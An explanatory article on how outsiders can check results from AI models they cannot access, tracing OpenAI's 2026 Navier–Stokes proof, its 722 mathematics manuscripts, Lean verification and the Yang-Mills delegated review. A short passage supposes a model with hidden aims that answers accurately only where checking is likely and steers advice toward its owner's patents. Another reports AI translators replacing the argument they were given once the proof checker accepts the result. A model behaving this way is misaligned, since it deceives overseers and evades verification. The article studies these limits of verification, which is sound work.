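# Checking scientific results that come from AI models outsiders cannot use

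## What it means to check a result from a closed model

In independent checking, scientists test a result that somebody else has reported by rerunning a calculation, repeating an experiment or working through a proof. Scientists trust a result more as it keeps passing these checks. Some results now come from artificial intelligence models that most scientists cannot use. The behaviour of such a model depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set by training on data. A developer can withhold the weights, the code and even access to query the model. A *restricted predictor* is an AI model that produces scientific predictions or results under conditions like these. The familiar example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a newer example, from mathematics, OpenAI published solutions to 377 hard problems in October 2026, obtained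 from models that the public cannot use, according to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026).

### Ways of checking

*Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), from the US National Academies, gives the usual definitions of reproduction and replication. Reproduction means getting consistent results from the same input data, with the same computational steps, code and conditions of analysis. For example, a second team runs the first team's script on the first team's temperature records and gets the same warming trend. If the result came from an AI model, the second team needs that model too. Replication means getting consistent results in a new study of the same question, with newly collected data. For example, another team sets out its own thermometers and finds a trend that agrees with the first within the margin of error.

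Neither reproducing nor replicating a result proves it true. As the National Academies point out, an unnoticed bug gives the same wrong answer on every rerun. A successful replication does not guarantee that the original study was correct, and a single failed one does not refute it. Even before closed models, several systematic efforts across various fields found that more than half of attempts to reproduce computational results failed, mainly because the original researchers had given too little detail about their data, code and workflow. The committee also accepted that some research will be hard to rerun, for instance because patient records are confidential or an instrument processes its data with proprietary software.

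Output verification is checking a result using only what the developer has published, without access to the model. If a model gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anybody can multiply them to check, wherever they came from. Other outputs take more work to verify. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a proposed drug molecule, which needs a laboratory experiment, called an assay, to measure properties such as how toxic it is or how well it binds to its target. This resembles replication, except that there is no earlier experiment to repeat. The check also has to cover the claim being made. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a Cambridge team found that the computer-checked version of one OpenAI proof did not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper.

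Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 200 days is well calibrated if rain falls on about 140 of them. Calibration can only be judged over a long record, so one dry day after a 70% forecast shows almost nothing. Even 100 forecasts leave some uncertainty. If each has a true chance of 70%, independently of the rest, the number that come true has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, and will land between 61 and 79 roughly nineteen times in twenty. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated and still be nearly useless.

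A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and most methods for estimating its confidence start from those probabilities. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that developers of closed models mostly withhold these probabilities, and that a confidence figure the model gives in words has no guaranteed relation to them. This hampers anyone who studies the model itself, but people who only want to know whether to believe the stated figures can still compare them with what happens, provided that enough dated forecasts are public.

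### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the developer lets people touch.

| Level of access | What an outsider can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Published outputs only | Test the proof, protein structure or forecast that the developer chose to publish | New answers, and the answers that the developer did not publish |
| Public queries | Ask new questions and compare the answers with known facts | The model's internal workings, and any assurance that next month's model will be the same |
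| Vetted use | Work with the model after the developer has approved an application, usually under conditions | Everything, for people who do not qualify; often the weights, for those who do |
| Inspection of weights | Run a fixed copy, trace its internal computations, train it further | Usually the training data and the history of the model's development |

Auditors of AI systems use their own terms for part of this scale. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, run them through the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the intermediate values computed while producing an answer, and the ability to train the system further. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities behind each output. Vetted use, also known as managed access, limits who can use a system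 and does not correspond to one level of access, so a vetted biologist might get a query box or the full weights. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, a protein design tool, to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Public queries seem like a reasonable minimum, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends them as one, arguing that they yield concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and show faithfully how it would behave in practice. The claim about behavior in practice seems too strong, because it holds only while the system in use is the one the auditor tested. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to tell whether a number is prime. The models' scores in June 2023 differed from those in March by as much as 60%, and both GPT-3.5 versions in the test have since become unavailable.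 Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, reports that nearly a hundred papers used Codex, a closed code-writing model from OpenAI, and that its closure made many of those studies irreproducible. A public chat service may also surround the model with hidden instructions, filters and search tools, so an outsider cannot tell which component is responsible for an answer.

Having the weights removes most of these difficulties, because anyone with a copy can rerun the same model for as long as the hardware lasts. However, the weights do not show where the model came from. An outsider can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, to confirm that nobody has altered it, but *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that the hash carries no information about the process that made the file. Repeating the training would not help, because a second run would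 not produce a bit-identical model even if everyone had behaved honestly.

### Why developers close their models

Developers usually cite the risk of misuse, commercial interests or cost as their reason for keeping a model closed. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) names the first two as the prominent reasons for keeping the details of biological AI tools private.

The worry about misuse is that a tool for designing useful molecules may also help somebody design harmful ones. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot monitor the model and has little power to revoke access, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release*. Even so, a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Keeping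 a tool closed does not guarantee control either. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found that AI coding agents could rebuild selected functions of some tools from the published paper and the training data, without the original code.

Commercial closure protects an investment from competitors. It can rule out even modest access, such as seeing the probabilities behind a model's outputs, because somebody who sees them may be able to work out the model's size and parts of its design. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk.

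Cost can shut scientists out of even a nominally open model. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, for anyone to download. To run it on their own premises, researchers needed at least eight high-end graphics processors, which Solaiman and colleagues priced at about $200,000 in early 2025, not including the servers. Giving outsiders access also takes up the developer's staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, supervise visitors and guard against leaks. Charnock and colleagues count this demand on staff among the main obstacles to outside testing.

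A developer's real reason for keeping a model closed matters because each reason calls for a different remedy. Money can cover the cost of giving outsiders access, and a contract or patent can often protect commercial interests, but neither prevents misuse. A developer may well have all three reasons, and an outsider who hears only about safety can't easily tell how much the other two matter.

### Four questions for a sceptic

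Somebody who doubts a result from a restricted predictor may be doubting any of four things:

1. Is this result right?
2. Did the model produce it in the way the developer claims?
3. How often is the model right?
4. Does the model have hidden aims?

Suppose a company announces a prediction from its unreleased model. The prediction is that if chemists swap one of an industrial enzyme's building blocks for another, the enzyme will keep working at 62 °C instead of failing at 50 °C. The model assigns this a probability of 80%. A university laboratory makes the altered enzyme, heats it to 62 °C, and finds that it still works.

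So the result is right, as far as one careful experiment can establish that, and the laboratory needed nothing from the company except the announcement. But the experiment doesn't show that the model produced the prediction. The company's chemists might have found the swap by trial and error and credited the model to please investors. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a technical remedy, at least in outline, in which trusted computers certify that a given output came from a given program and input. Such a certificate would have shown where the company's prediction came from, but not whether it was correct.

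The successful experiment is also weak evidence of how often the model is right. Perhaps the company tested fifty of the model's predictions in its own laboratory and announced one that worked. Even a model that is right one time in ten would have about a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of at least one success in fifty independent tries. To learn the success rate, outsiders also need the failures, or a list of predictions that the company fixed before anyone ran the tests. Suppose such a list has 500 predictions, each with 80% confidence, and 400 come true. That is good evidence that the model is calibrated at that level of confidence, but outsiders still do not know whether its next prediction will be correct.

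A model could pass all of these checks and still have hidden aims. It might recommend enzymes its owner has patented over equally good ones the owner has not, and every recommendation would pass every laboratory test. It might also answer accurately where somebody is likely to check and less accurately elsewhere, so a record built from checked answers would look excellent. Conversely, a model with no aims can be bad at chemistry. The problem matters most for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, because its safety depends on whether it has hidden aims.

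How much access a sceptic needs depends on the kind of claim being checked. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that a closed model is good enough for producing one-off solutions that others can verify, and for showing that a system can do a certain task at all. They judge closed models adequate for measuring general performance only in principle, if developers would guarantee stable versions, and inadequate for explaining behaviour by the model's internal mechanisms.

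### The argument for a conflict

The difficulty that closed models pose for science fits into a short argument:

1. A claim enters shared knowledge only if people other than its author can check it.
2. Checking a claim needs access to the model that produced it.
3. Some models should not be accessible.
4. So some true results stay outside shared knowledge.

The conclusion also assumes that the inaccessible models get some things right, which few people would dispute. Anyone who dislikes the conclusion has to give up or weaken a premise, and the proposed remedies differ in which premise they target.

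Outsiders can often check whether a single result is right without access to the model that produced it. If a model gives the product of 83 and 97, for example, anyone can do the multiplication. Outsiders can also replicate a result with a separate instrument or a separately built model, or score forecasts against later events. They are more likely to need access to judge the model's general reliability, because they depend on the developer for a complete record, and more likely still to need it to check for hidden aims.

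Campaigners for openness dispute the premise that some models should stay inaccessible. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) observe that companies own the most advanced systems for mathematical reasoning, and call on mathematicians to build their own infrastructure with open code and community oversight. This is a good answer when models are closed for commercial reasons and, with enough public money, when the obstacle is cost. The一risk of misuse is harder to answer. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, finds private ownership of fundamental knowledge deeply objectionable, but Infobae reports that he accepts secrecy for something like a technique that could break the encryption behind internet commerce. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness for most systems but asks whether some future models will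 be too capable to open safely to any degree.

Managed access is a less direct challenge to the same premise. The argument is valid only if "access" means the same thing in the second and third premises, which it may not. Checking a model's protein predictions might require a few hundred supervised queries, while serious misuse might require the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend arrangements like this, in which evaluators run deep tests through a controlled interface and never hold a copy of the model. The problem is then deciding who gets access. OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised $5 million to a Simons Foundation fund that will give some mathematicians access to their models. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told a meeting at the Royal Society that no institution in Romania, where she was born, can apply. Bridson contrasted the companies with CERN, the European physics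 laboratory, where a research board with scientific advisers decides who may use the collider.

Delegation, finally, drops the requirement that other people be able to check. A committee reads the secret proof, or an auditor inspects the weights, and everybody else takes their word. Scientists already take much on trust, since nobody rederives everything they cite, but a reader who doubts an ordinary paper can at least examine the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drawn up by a working group of mathematicians and other scholars, treats that possibility as essential to mathematics. It allows that an argument may be extremely long or difficult, but holds that in principle nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it. By that standard, a proof that a committee has approved but nobody else may read is not yet part of shared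 knowledge, however competent the committee.

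## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: checking results without the model

Mathematicians could read OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations as soon as the company published it on 8 September 2026, but they could not use the model that found it. The equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI argued that it need not. In its solution, a vortex forms and intensifies until the flow stops being smooth after a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to put it into a form a computer could check, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The Clay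 Institute called the problem "apparently" solved and said the proof still needed examination.

OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August, eleven days before that announcement. On 21 September, the company said in a statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing open problems. It did not name them, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that some mathematicians complained they could not verify claims without seeing any proofs.

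The proofs followed on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts that OpenAI sorted into 372 families. A family can include a main result and its consequences or a second proof of it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Some reports, such as ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, give a count of 377 results instead. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium problems. Other manuscripts claim a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and a theoretically faster method for multiplying matrices.

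### How Lean checks a proof

Much of the confidence in the Navier–Stokes result comes from Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *Formalisation* is the translation of a mathematical statement and its proof into a language like Lean, so that a computer can check them. For a small example, let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. Proving it in Lean takes four steps:

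1. Somebody writes the statement in Lean: for every real number x, if x ≥ −1, then x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0. Every symbol has a precise definition in Lean or its libraries, right down to what a real number is.
2. They write the argument. The polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The square cannot be negative, and neither can x + 1 when x is at least −1, so their product cannot be negative either.
3. Lean expands the argument into a proof object, a complete record in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem that justifies it. Helper programs called tactics do much of this work, such as multiplying out the brackets to confirm the factorisation.
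4. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, goes through the record. It confirms that each step follows from Lean's logical rules and that the whole record proves the statement from step 1.

Anyone who wrote a false factorisation in step 2 would get an error message instead of a theorem.

People who rely on a Lean proof have to trust the kernel, but they do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof. If the kernel works properly, it rejects any false step caused by a bug in a tactic or a guess by an AI model, so a Lean proof from a closed model is as reliable as one from a professor. The kernel is small enough for specialists to inspect, and programmers have written separate checkers that can recheck the same record.

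An author can cheat by writing "sorry" in place of a step, which makes Lean treat the step as proved, or by assuming the hard part as a new axiom. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, so an outsider can find both tricks in seconds. OpenAI's code for ten earlier results, published in August, contained no "sorry", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems*.

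The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, if the author declares 3 and 5 to be natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean, because the natural numbers have no negatives. A careless statement can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Any statement about all numbers that are both above 1 and below 0 is true, whatever its conclusion. In a long chain of definitions, a contradiction like this might be hard to spot.

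A person who knows the subject has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, because no kernel can do this. For Navier–Stokes, that means comparing the Lean definitions of a smooth flow, a solution and a blow-up with the Clay Institute's description of the problem. This is much less work than reading the proof. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) records the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October. It recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice rather than replace it, and that subject experts guide the building of the formal libraries.

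### When the paper and the code differ

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper in ordinary mathematical English and as Lean code. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed why the paper could be wrong even if Lean accepts the code.

They began with the polynomial above, giving ChatGPT the true theorem and a bad proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it found the right factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof, so the theorem passed the check even though the supplied argument was wrong.

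ChatGPT can replace a correct argument in the same way. In another test, they gave it a sound proof that if you square a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of the result never add up to a negative number. The proof first changed coordinates to make the matrix diagonal. ChatGPT's Lean version skipped that step and used the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all the original entries. This proof is valid, but it is not the one the user asked ChatGPT to translate.

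This happens because people usually judge an AI system successful once Lean accepts its proof of the target theorem. The system revises its code until that happens, and nothing rewards it for keeping the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

#### The missing derivative

Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in the Navier–Stokes release. One of their examples is Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper, which concerns functions on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. Given a function F whose average is zero, the lemma provides a function G whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. It also bounds the size of G and its first m derivatives, using a bound on the derivatives of F. The paper's version requires bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5.

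The extra derivative comes from how the two proofs bound a sum. Both break F up into waves, each with a frequency k. To recover the second function, they divide each wave by a number that can be as small as roughly 1/(1 + |k|), which can multiply the wave's size by about 1 + |k|. Taking m derivatives can multiply it by about (1 + |k|)ᵐ more. If m + 4 derivatives of F are controlled, each wave in F has size at most about (1 + |k|) to the power −(m + 4), so it contributes at most about (1 + |k|)⁻³ to the result. The number of waves with frequency near r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r⁻³, or r⁻², over all r, which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets the power −4 instead of −3, so its sum converges faster than it needs to.

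The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same kind of conclusion. The paper's calculation still looks right, provided the earlier estimate it relies on for the small number is right, so the mismatch isn't evidence of an error in the paper. But readers might have thought Lean had checked this step, when it had checked only the weaker version.

The paper and Lean versions differ more in the other example, a bound on the effect of pressure that helps show that two solutions of the problem must be the same. OpenAI's paper bounds the effect using only the size of the difference between the two solutions, while the Lean bound also uses how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The paper relies on a published theorem that the Lean proof doesn't need. Neither bound is better in every respect, since the Lean bound holds at every moment and the paper's holds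 only at almost every moment.

Outsiders could find these mismatches without the model that wrote the proof. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT, using GPT-6 Astra, what they suspected about each passage, and it described each mismatch after about three minutes. Their questions were leading, but anyone can check the answers against the published paper and code. The researchers also checked both examples by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

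#### What the study undermines

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they make no claim about whether the paper's proof is right. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers, thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

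The study does undermine the use of the Lean code as proof that the paper is correct. OpenAI describes the code as formalising "the results presented in" its papers, which may be accurate if "results" means only the main theorems. But a mathematician who wants to know why fluids can blow up will read the paper, and might reuse one of its lemmas in other work. Lean has not checked at least two of the paper's estimates as written, so they need the same peer review as the estimates in any other paper.

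Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in general. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. This result covers all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a few experts can still compare one paper with its Lean code. They could also ask an AI system to translate the Lean proof back into English, though somebody would then have to check that translation too.

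### The results without Lean proofs

Only about 42% of the main results in the October manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each of the 372 families has one main result, roughly 216 results had no Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results could have problems, and Infobae reports that the company described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

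On 7 October, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean catches this sort of mistake, which a tired human reader can easily miss.

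Mint reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. In total, it withdrew or revised 17 of the 722, or about 2.4%. This figure covers only the faults people found early on, so the true error rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

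The blogger thezvi is more optimistic and argues that many mathematicians would love to catch OpenAI in a mistake, and would have found far more by now if the checking inside the model were poor. This argument has some force for famous problems, which many experts want to read about, but less for obscure ones and less still for manuscripts that experts can't follow. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at did better at citing other people's work.

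Mathematicians have not reached a shared verdict on the release as a whole. Michael Douglas of Harvard said it began a new era for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics described it as a show of power rather than scholarship and urged mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. Mathematicians who spoke to the press expected that understanding all of it would take months or years.

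### The failures that OpenAI did not publish

If the model proved the Unique Games Conjecture after failing on 3,000 other problems, the proof would still be valid. But for results without Lean proofs, the number of failures affects how much a reader should trust each one.

Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems and correctly solves 350. Suppose also that it writes a convincing but wrong proof for one in fifty of the other 3,650, which makes 73 wrong proofs. If the company publishes every convincing proof, about one in six published results will be wrong. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's model may do much better. But when a model fails far more often than it succeeds, even a small rate of convincing mistakes can make a noticeable share of the published results wrong. Checking proofs in Lean catches these mistakes, but only where somebody has formalised the result.

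OpenAI published the rough total of 4,000 problems, which is more than it disclosed in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes the August release as ten results, each on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) remarked at the time that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

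The total still does not give a useful success rate. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family might cover several problems, and OpenAI left out solutions that it did not find significant. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the problems the model failed to solve were harder than the ones it solved or similar to them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model could not solve, and says that this is how open science works.

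OpenAI reported its attempts more fully earlier in the year. In February, mathematicians set ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten and shares the attempts. Because people outside OpenAI chose the problems, readers could tell that it had left none out.

### Claims about how the model found the proofs

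OpenAI also told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. The exceptions included the result on the Riemann zeta function, for which people also edited the text. It said the average October result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. For Navier–Stokes, by contrast, OpenAI had used a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

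If these claims are true, research mathematics may soon become very cheap, but a valid proof does not show how the model found it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports Sutherland's view that people should treat the single-agent claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results (strictly speaking, reproduce them).

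To reproduce the results, outsiders would need the version of the model that OpenAI used in October, or a set of new problems of similar difficulty. A later version may have trained on the October manuscripts, and could repeat a proof instead of finding it. Outsiders would also need the prompts, since a prompt can contain a hint. Engadget and International Business Times both report that OpenAI did not publish them. However, thezvi quotes an instruction from the prompt that even for an open problem "the intention is that you should resolve it". Perhaps this line comes from a general template, and OpenAI withheld the versions for individual problems.

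It isn't clear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anybody at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had generated the questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked about this.

Outsiders can at least try the same problems on publicly available models. One user, whom thezvi quotes, claimed to have solved some of them beforehand with agents running on such models. If others confirmed this, OpenAI's account of what its model can do would be more plausible. But that confirmation would not show how OpenAI's own proofs came about, which would take something like full logs of the work or a cryptographic certificate.

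The dispute over Navier–Stokes depends on evidence of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the problem. According to Information Age, they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas, and then spent some $15 million on computing to find a solution. El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* describes the accusation as building on their work without credit. OpenAI denies the allegations.

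Buckmaster has also said, according to ČT24, that it is still unclear whether mathematicians who use AI models such as OpenAI's have unknowingly supplied information that helped the AI reach the solution before them. This could have happened without anyone copying on purpose. To test it, an investigator would need to know what data OpenAI used in training and what information the agents had access to during those 88 hours. Outsiders can use the published paper and code to check whether two arguments are similar, but the similarity might come from copying, a common source in the literature or independent discovery. They cannot tell which from what OpenAI has released.

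### What the advisory group asked for

The criticism of the Navier–Stokes announcement led to the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). On 11 September, 27 Fields Medallists published an open letter objecting to AI companies' use of open problems to measure their models. OpenAI then approached some mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. According to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. AGMAI's nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. The members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions.

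Some mathematicians suspected that the group would serve as cover for OpenAI. Hairer (2026), who had signed the open letter himself, replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that only the nine members take part in the group's discussions, and that nothing they have signed restricts what they may say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality. He also wrote that it would be naive to expect AI companies not to bend the group's advice to suit their public relations. He was soon proved partly right, though OpenAI was not necessarily at fault. Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the October results, but according to Mediafax, the group had stressed that its involvement did not validate them.

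AGMAI published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, after a survey that drew over 600 replies. It first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. The rest of the advice is for companies that continue. A mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody understands the proof yet, the company should follow a longer list of steps. The table compares the main steps with what OpenAI did in October.

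| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | OpenAI plans to continue, according to The Indian Express |
| Search the literature, cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Uneven quality; OpenAI promises better citations and exposition in future |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls, and record changes | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with earlier versions kept public |
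| Name the model; publish the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost | Model unnamed; reasoning summaries for 10 families; an average computing figure; prompts reportedly withheld |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state which ones lack it | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Explain how problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | A total of about 4,000 problems, with no list of failures |
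| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | A promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI said that the group's advice had informed the release and that it was still exploring repositories hosted by the mathematical community, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did best on the recommendations that help readers check individual proofs, and worse on disclosing the prompts and failures, which outsiders need to judge the model. Publishing a list of failed problems would probably take little effort and would not reveal the model's weights, so the usual reasons for withholding information don't obviously explain why OpenAI left it out.

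AGMAI recommends that companies cite the papers in which ideas first appeared, even if the model discovered them independently. This would ease disputes like the one over Navier–Stokes, because readers could give credit without first establishing what the model had seen. Scientific American reported a similar complaint about the August results from the mathematician Fournier-Facio, who said OpenAI's initial press release overlooked recent human progress on one of the problems. OpenAI replied that it was holding itself to the standards expected of human mathematicians, and planned small updates to the paper. The recommendation helps less when the ideas were unpublished, because there may be no paper to cite.

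AGMAI also asks for technical details that make a Lean proof easier to trust, such as a "challenge file" that holds the formal statement separately from its proof. A mathematician can read the short statement, and a program called comparator can then confirm that the long proof establishes exactly that statement. This guards against a valid proof of a different statement, but not against the mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found, because neither step checks the argument in the accompanying paper. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, told the Royal Society meeting in October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

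### Why experiments have no proof checker

Outsiders could check as much as they did because a complete formal proof contains all the evidence for its theorem. Anyone with the file and a computer can run the kernel and get the same result.

The reasoning in a closed model's output cannot settle whether a prediction about the physical world is correct. If the model predicts the shape of a protein, somebody has to measure the protein, and the measurement may be expensive or wrong. If the model gives a 70% chance that a hurricane will reach a certain coast, people have to wait and see where it goes.

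Lean can help with the parts of science that are pure deduction. In a drug trial, for example, it could confirm that a statistical result follows from the recorded blood pressures, but not that the nurses took the readings properly or that the patients swallowed the pills.

The same limit applies to Navier–Stokes. The Lean proof is about the equations, which treat a fluid as continuous. Water is made of molecules, so the equations must stop describing it well once a vortex shrinks far enough. Somebody would have to do an experiment to find out what the water does then.

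## The Yang-Mills proof: a committee checks on everyone's behalf

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies most of particle physics. Unlike the 722 mathematics manuscripts from earlier that month, which anyone could download, this proof went to five physicists, who kept it private while they examined it. In this kind of checking, called *delegated verification*, a few people see the evidence and everyone else relies on their verdict.

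### What it means for the theory to exist

Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the weak and strong nuclear forces, and experiments agree extremely closely with their predictions, as Mint reports. Mathematicians still asked whether the theory exists, because nobody had shown that its central calculation makes sense without approximations.

The theory describes fields, which have a value at every point of space and time. To predict something, physicists average over every possible arrangement of the fields, weighting each one by e⁻ˢ. The number S grows as the fields vary more sharply, so arrangements with very sharp variations count for little. But continuous space has infinitely many points, so the average is over infinitely many variables and may have no definite value.

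Physicists avoid this problem by replacing space and time with a grid. A box with ten points along each of its four dimensions has 10,000 points, so the average is an ordinary calculation, though a huge one. To recover the original theory, they have to shrink the spacing towards zero and let the box grow without limit. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of points in the same box by 16.

A proof of existence has to show that the averages approach fixed values as the grid becomes finer and larger, and that the resulting theory obeys the basic rules of quantum field theory. It also has to show that this theory is Yang-Mills theory. The fields might, for example, stop interacting in the limit, leaving a much simpler theory in which particles pass through one another.

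The Millennium Prize problem also asks for a proof that the theory has a *mass gap*, a minimum amount of energy needed to create a particle from empty space. Electromagnetism has no such minimum, because its particle, the photon, has no mass and can carry any amount of energy, however small. Physicists expect the Yang-Mills theory of the strong force to have one, even though gluons, which carry the force, have no rest mass. *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* (Antipov, 2026) describes a related puzzle, which is that ordinary matter gets most of its mass from the motion and interaction of particles rather than from the masses of its quarks.

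OpenAI did not claim to have proved the mass gap. Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study, who helped write the official description of the problem, told Mint that the existence proof was a "very important milestone" but unlikely to change how physicists work. He said a proof of the mass gap might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, and guessed that such a proof was still far off.

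### From announcement to release

OpenAI's model wrote its Yang-Mills proof on 9 September, and the company finished translating it into Lean on 16 October, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*. The announcement ten days later also covered a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how slow certain computer calculations must be.

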